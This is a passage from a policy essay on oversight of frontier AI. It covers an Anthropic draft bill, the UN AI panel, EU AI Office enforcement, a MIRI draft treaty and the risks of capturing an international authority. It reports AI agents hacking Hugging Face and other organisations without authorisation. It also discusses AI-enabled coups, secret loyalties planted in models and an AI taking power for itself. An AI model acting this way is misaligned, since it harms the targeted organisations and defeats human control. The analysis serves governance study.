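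Safety advocates reacted angrily when Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He has a point, because in June the government needed only a letter, and under this draft it would need evidence, a lawsuit and a sympathetic judge. The evidence could also come from evaluators the developers pay.

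Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz (2026) found this reply inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft, including its wording on state laws.

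The company had just lost sales because of an order issued without a hearing, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. It would also benefit from a law that made blocks very rare. Either motive would lead to much the same text, so the draft is better judged by whether the government could use it in time to stop a catastrophe.

### Are the limits too slow for an emergency?

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. A verifier that took its full 72 hours to refer a similar danger to officials would do so after the attack was over. If officials then had to wait for a hearing or a judge before acting, critics could fairly say that the law protected the developer better than it protected everyone else.

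This objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than it first appears. The 72 hours are a maximum, and the secretary doesn't have to wait for a referral. A provisional order can take effect without a prior hearing, and a lawsuit doesn't suspend it. Even where a judge must approve an order, approval need not take long. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours and without hearing the other side, and those orders can last up to 14 days. A bill like Anthropic's could use the same procedure, as long as a judge with technical advice was always on call.

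Slow detection may also do more harm than slow procedure. California alleges that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. Even an emergency power with few limits would not have helped in the days before that. Faster incident reporting and evaluators inside the company would save more time than removing the developer's right to a hearing.

The objection is much stronger when a danger grows gradually. A model that speeds up AI research might never create an "imminent" risk, yet each month it could leave officials less able to control the next model. This kind of danger calls for standing authority rather than an emergency order. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI that kind of authority, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Because the danger develops over months, officials would lose little by holding a proper hearing and publishing their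 reasons before using the authority.

For sudden dangers, the government has to issue the order before a court reviews it. Congress could still allow a court to review a provisional order after a week, and leave the order in force during the review. The government would respond as quickly as under the July bill, but the secretary could no longer block a model for 45 days without facing a court.

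## What changes when an oversight body has authority across countries?

A country's laws can keep a dangerous model away from users in that country, but a company can still sell the model elsewhere, and AI agents can attack computers in another country within seconds. An oversight body with authority in many countries would be harder to avoid. If it were captured, it would also do more harm, because the companies and people it treated unfairly would have fewer places to go.

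A UN panel can only assess AI. The EU AI Office can fine developers and take models off the market in 27 countries. Several draft treaties would set up a worldwide system to halt dangerous AI development.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to non-military AI. Its 40 members publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add shorter briefs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel cannot set or enforce rules. In its first brief, on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the panel concluded that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Neither OpenAI nor any government had to respond to the brief.

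Under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that more than 2,600 people applied and that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates.

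In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved all 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel in a single vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Ukraine abstained and objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Voting on the whole list makes it harder for a powerful government to strike out a scientist it dislikes, but it also leaves countries no way to reject one member who has a conflict of interest.

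Governments still have ways to influence the panel. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could replace every member at once, which staggered terms would have prevented. A review of UN digital policy due in 2027 also lets it decide whether the panel should continue. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend a large bloc of countries.

The panel also depends on voluntary contributions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The UN's technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, although governments had been unwilling to give that office the job, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. UN agencies compete for mandates and money, so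 an agency that staffs the panel could be tempted to steer it towards its own programmes. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need approval from anyone at the UN.

Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, recalls that they wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, has governments approve its summaries line by line. A government can therefore weaken a sentence it dislikes, but once it has approved the text, it can't easily dismiss it. The process is also slow. Climate assessments take six or seven years, which would be far too long for AI.

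Industry could also influence the panel. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues want full publication and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, but they stress that the missing details are not evidence of capture. They also noticed that the panel's first report relied heavily on developers' own evidence about what their models can do, even though it warned about developers assessing themselves. A company could influence the panel's conclusions through that evidence without approaching a member.

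The panel would become a much more valuable target if a treaty made its findings the trigger for a ban.

### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, order the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

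Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

The Office can regulate American and Chinese companies because they want European customers. A developer could escape its authority by giving up the European market and continuing to train its models at home. If a developer earned a tenth of its revenue in the EU, leaving would cost it more in one year than the largest possible fine. Most companies would therefore rather pay than leave, but one that thought a European order would make it lose its lead over competitors might leave.

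The Office has less protection from political capture than a fully independent regulator would. The Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also negotiates trade agreements and proposes laws, so a government could offer its support on another matter in exchange for leniency towards a favoured developer. But no single government can give the Office orders, the 27 member states often want different things, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

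### Lobbying over the code and the simplification package

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

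Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, reported that the large developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had much more limited contact. This is good evidence that developers had a better chance to shape the code, but it doesn't show which passages they changed. The drafters also had a legitimate reason to ask developers which tests were feasible.

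In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act by postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and extending relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. The Council of the EU justified the extension by citing the burden on companies that outgrow the legal definition of a small business. Parliament completed its first reading in June 2026 (Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)).

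Critics of the industry saw the package as a concession to lobbying. The package is weaker evidence of capture by frontier developers, because the Commission's powers over their models still took effect on the planned date. OpenAI is also far too large to benefit from relief for medium-sized firms.

The Commission also proposed that the AI Office alone supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer could then no longer benefit from a weak or friendly national regulator, but it would need to influence only one office instead of many.

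### The first enforcement cases

The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because developers don't control what arrives through them.

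Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

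OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). A testing institute that relies on developers' permission could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes testing. If they are right, the Office can recall a model that is on sale but can do little about an unreleased one that has already attacked somebody. The Commission could reply that the duty to notify it begins while a model is still in development, so the Act must cover some of what happens before release.

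None of these steps was a fine or an order to change a model, and the Office may have too few staff to take many cases further. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one staff member for each company that received a request.

### The nuclear comparison

Proposals for a world authority often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a starting point. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar body for AI in 2023 (*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023).

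The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but relies on states to enforce the rules. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and each negotiates the details of inspections with the agency. Inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material at its sites and use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. If they find a breach, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

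North Korea shows the weakness of this arrangement. It expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning but did not agree on any measure that stopped it.

The same arrangement limits what anyone could gain by capturing the agency. They could hide a violation or accuse an innocent country, but they would not gain bombs or an army, though they might gain secrets. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection mission in Iraq as cover for spying. The danger would be greater with AI, because an inspector with full access to a model could take the model itself by copying its weights.

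AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriched uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they have many harmless uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. An AI authority could not make that exception for the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

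### A draft treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction. In 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the most dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely.

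The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. To enforce the ban, the coalition would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A smaller cluster could not easily exceed the limit, because even 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations if each performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second.

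The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Such research is much harder to police than chips, because someone can develop a better training method with little equipment. MIRI's researchers describe their thresholds as best guesses that need more study, and expect governments to settle many of the details separately, as they did for nuclear inspections.

States would do most of the enforcing here too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a version of the treaty that would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" against development in countries outside the treaty. "Reasonable" could mean a trade sanction to one government and sabotage to another. A powerful state could use such a clause as a pretext to attack a competitor's industry.

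A worldwide ban would also make an exemption very valuable. If everyone else stopped at 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and one government secretly trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup>, that government would have used a hundred times as much computing power as any competitor lawfully could. The better the authority enforced the ban on others, the longer that lead would last.

Voting rules can make an exemption harder to obtain, but they then also make it easier to block safe projects. Suppose 15 governments sit on the authority's council, and it needs ten votes to declare a violation. Six friendly governments could then protect a cheat. If the council instead needed ten votes to permit a large training run, a cheat would have to win over ten governments, but any six could stop a project that the other nine considered safe.

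The United States has rejected the idea of a world authority over a concern close to political capture. According to the Inquirer, a US official said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The United States objected even to the UN panel, which can't give orders to anyone.

### When nobody could reverse the capture

Regulators usually don't stay captured forever. Voters change the government, a court intervenes, or an employee talks to a reporter. Control of the most capable AI might let whoever captured an authority prevent all three.

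Capture is a much greater risk when nobody can undo it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority has a 1% chance of being captured each year. If courts or voters undo a capture after five years on average, the authority will be in the wrong hands about 5% of the time. If nobody can undo it, the chance of permanent capture within 50 years is about 40%. A risk that a country might accept for a pollution regulator could therefore be unacceptable for a body with lasting control over AI.

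*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such control might arise. People who seize power today need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers could do their work instead.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could go wrong. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. Somebody could give a widely used model a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people could have AI capabilities that nobody else can use. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and says even established democracies are vulnerable.

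Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments increase their oversight of frontier AI projects and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share frontier systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A world authority could support these measures, but a coup could also begin within it. The danger depends largely on what the authority controls.

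| What the authority does | What somebody who captured it would gain |
|---|---|
| Inspects chips and training runs | Secrets, and the ability to hide or invent a violation |
| Decides who may train the most capable models | An exemption for one country or company while the others stop |
| Runs the only project allowed to build them | Sole use of the most capable AI |

### One project or several?

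Some people want governments to pool frontier AI development in one international project, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. The project would have no competitors, so it could delay a model for a year without being overtaken. There would also be only one developer to inspect and one set of model weights to guard.

But a single project would concentrate capabilities in the way Davidson and colleagues fear. If several developers have comparable models, one can test another's model for hidden loyalties, and a government under attack from one system may be able to defend itself with another. With a single project, the only experts who understood the most capable model would work for the project's leaders. A thief or an infiltrator would also need to get into only one project.

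Supporters of a single authority can answer that power may concentrate without one. If the cost of frontier models keeps rising, most developers may drop out and leave one company or government in the lead. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* reports the UN panel's warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over AI's standards and safeguards. Without a world authority, those countries might realistically end up depending on the US government, the Chinese government or a chief executive they did not choose. A council of rival governments would at least include members with a reason to expose a takeover.

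The reply is convincing against anyone who assumes that having no authority is safe. It doesn't show that one project would be safer than several, and it supports inspection more strongly than joint development. An authority that inspected developers without holding their models could detect a dangerous concentration of power, and a coup leader who captured the authority would still have to capture a developer.

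### Premises nobody has tested

The fear of an irreversible coup assumes that AI can replace the thousands of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, which no AI has done. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face makes the idea more plausible, but controlling a country is much harder than breaking into a company's computers. The argument also assumes that whoever leads in AI could keep the lead, or act before others caught up.

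It also assumes that the AI would obey the people attempting the coup. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such people would make it easier for a disobedient AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the attempt and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

The case for a treaty also has gaps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it must still be shown that a treaty is the best way to prevent it and that governments must adopt one now. In its view, the argument behind the treaty supports these two claims far less fully than the claim that superintelligence is dangerous.

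Rival powers have also never verified a limit on each other's AI training. The United States and China could test verification on a small scale by letting inspectors count the chips in a few data centres and check what they were running, without getting access to any model. Even a successful trial would leave open whether inspectors could find a secret data centre, or whether better training methods would soon make a limit on computing power useless.
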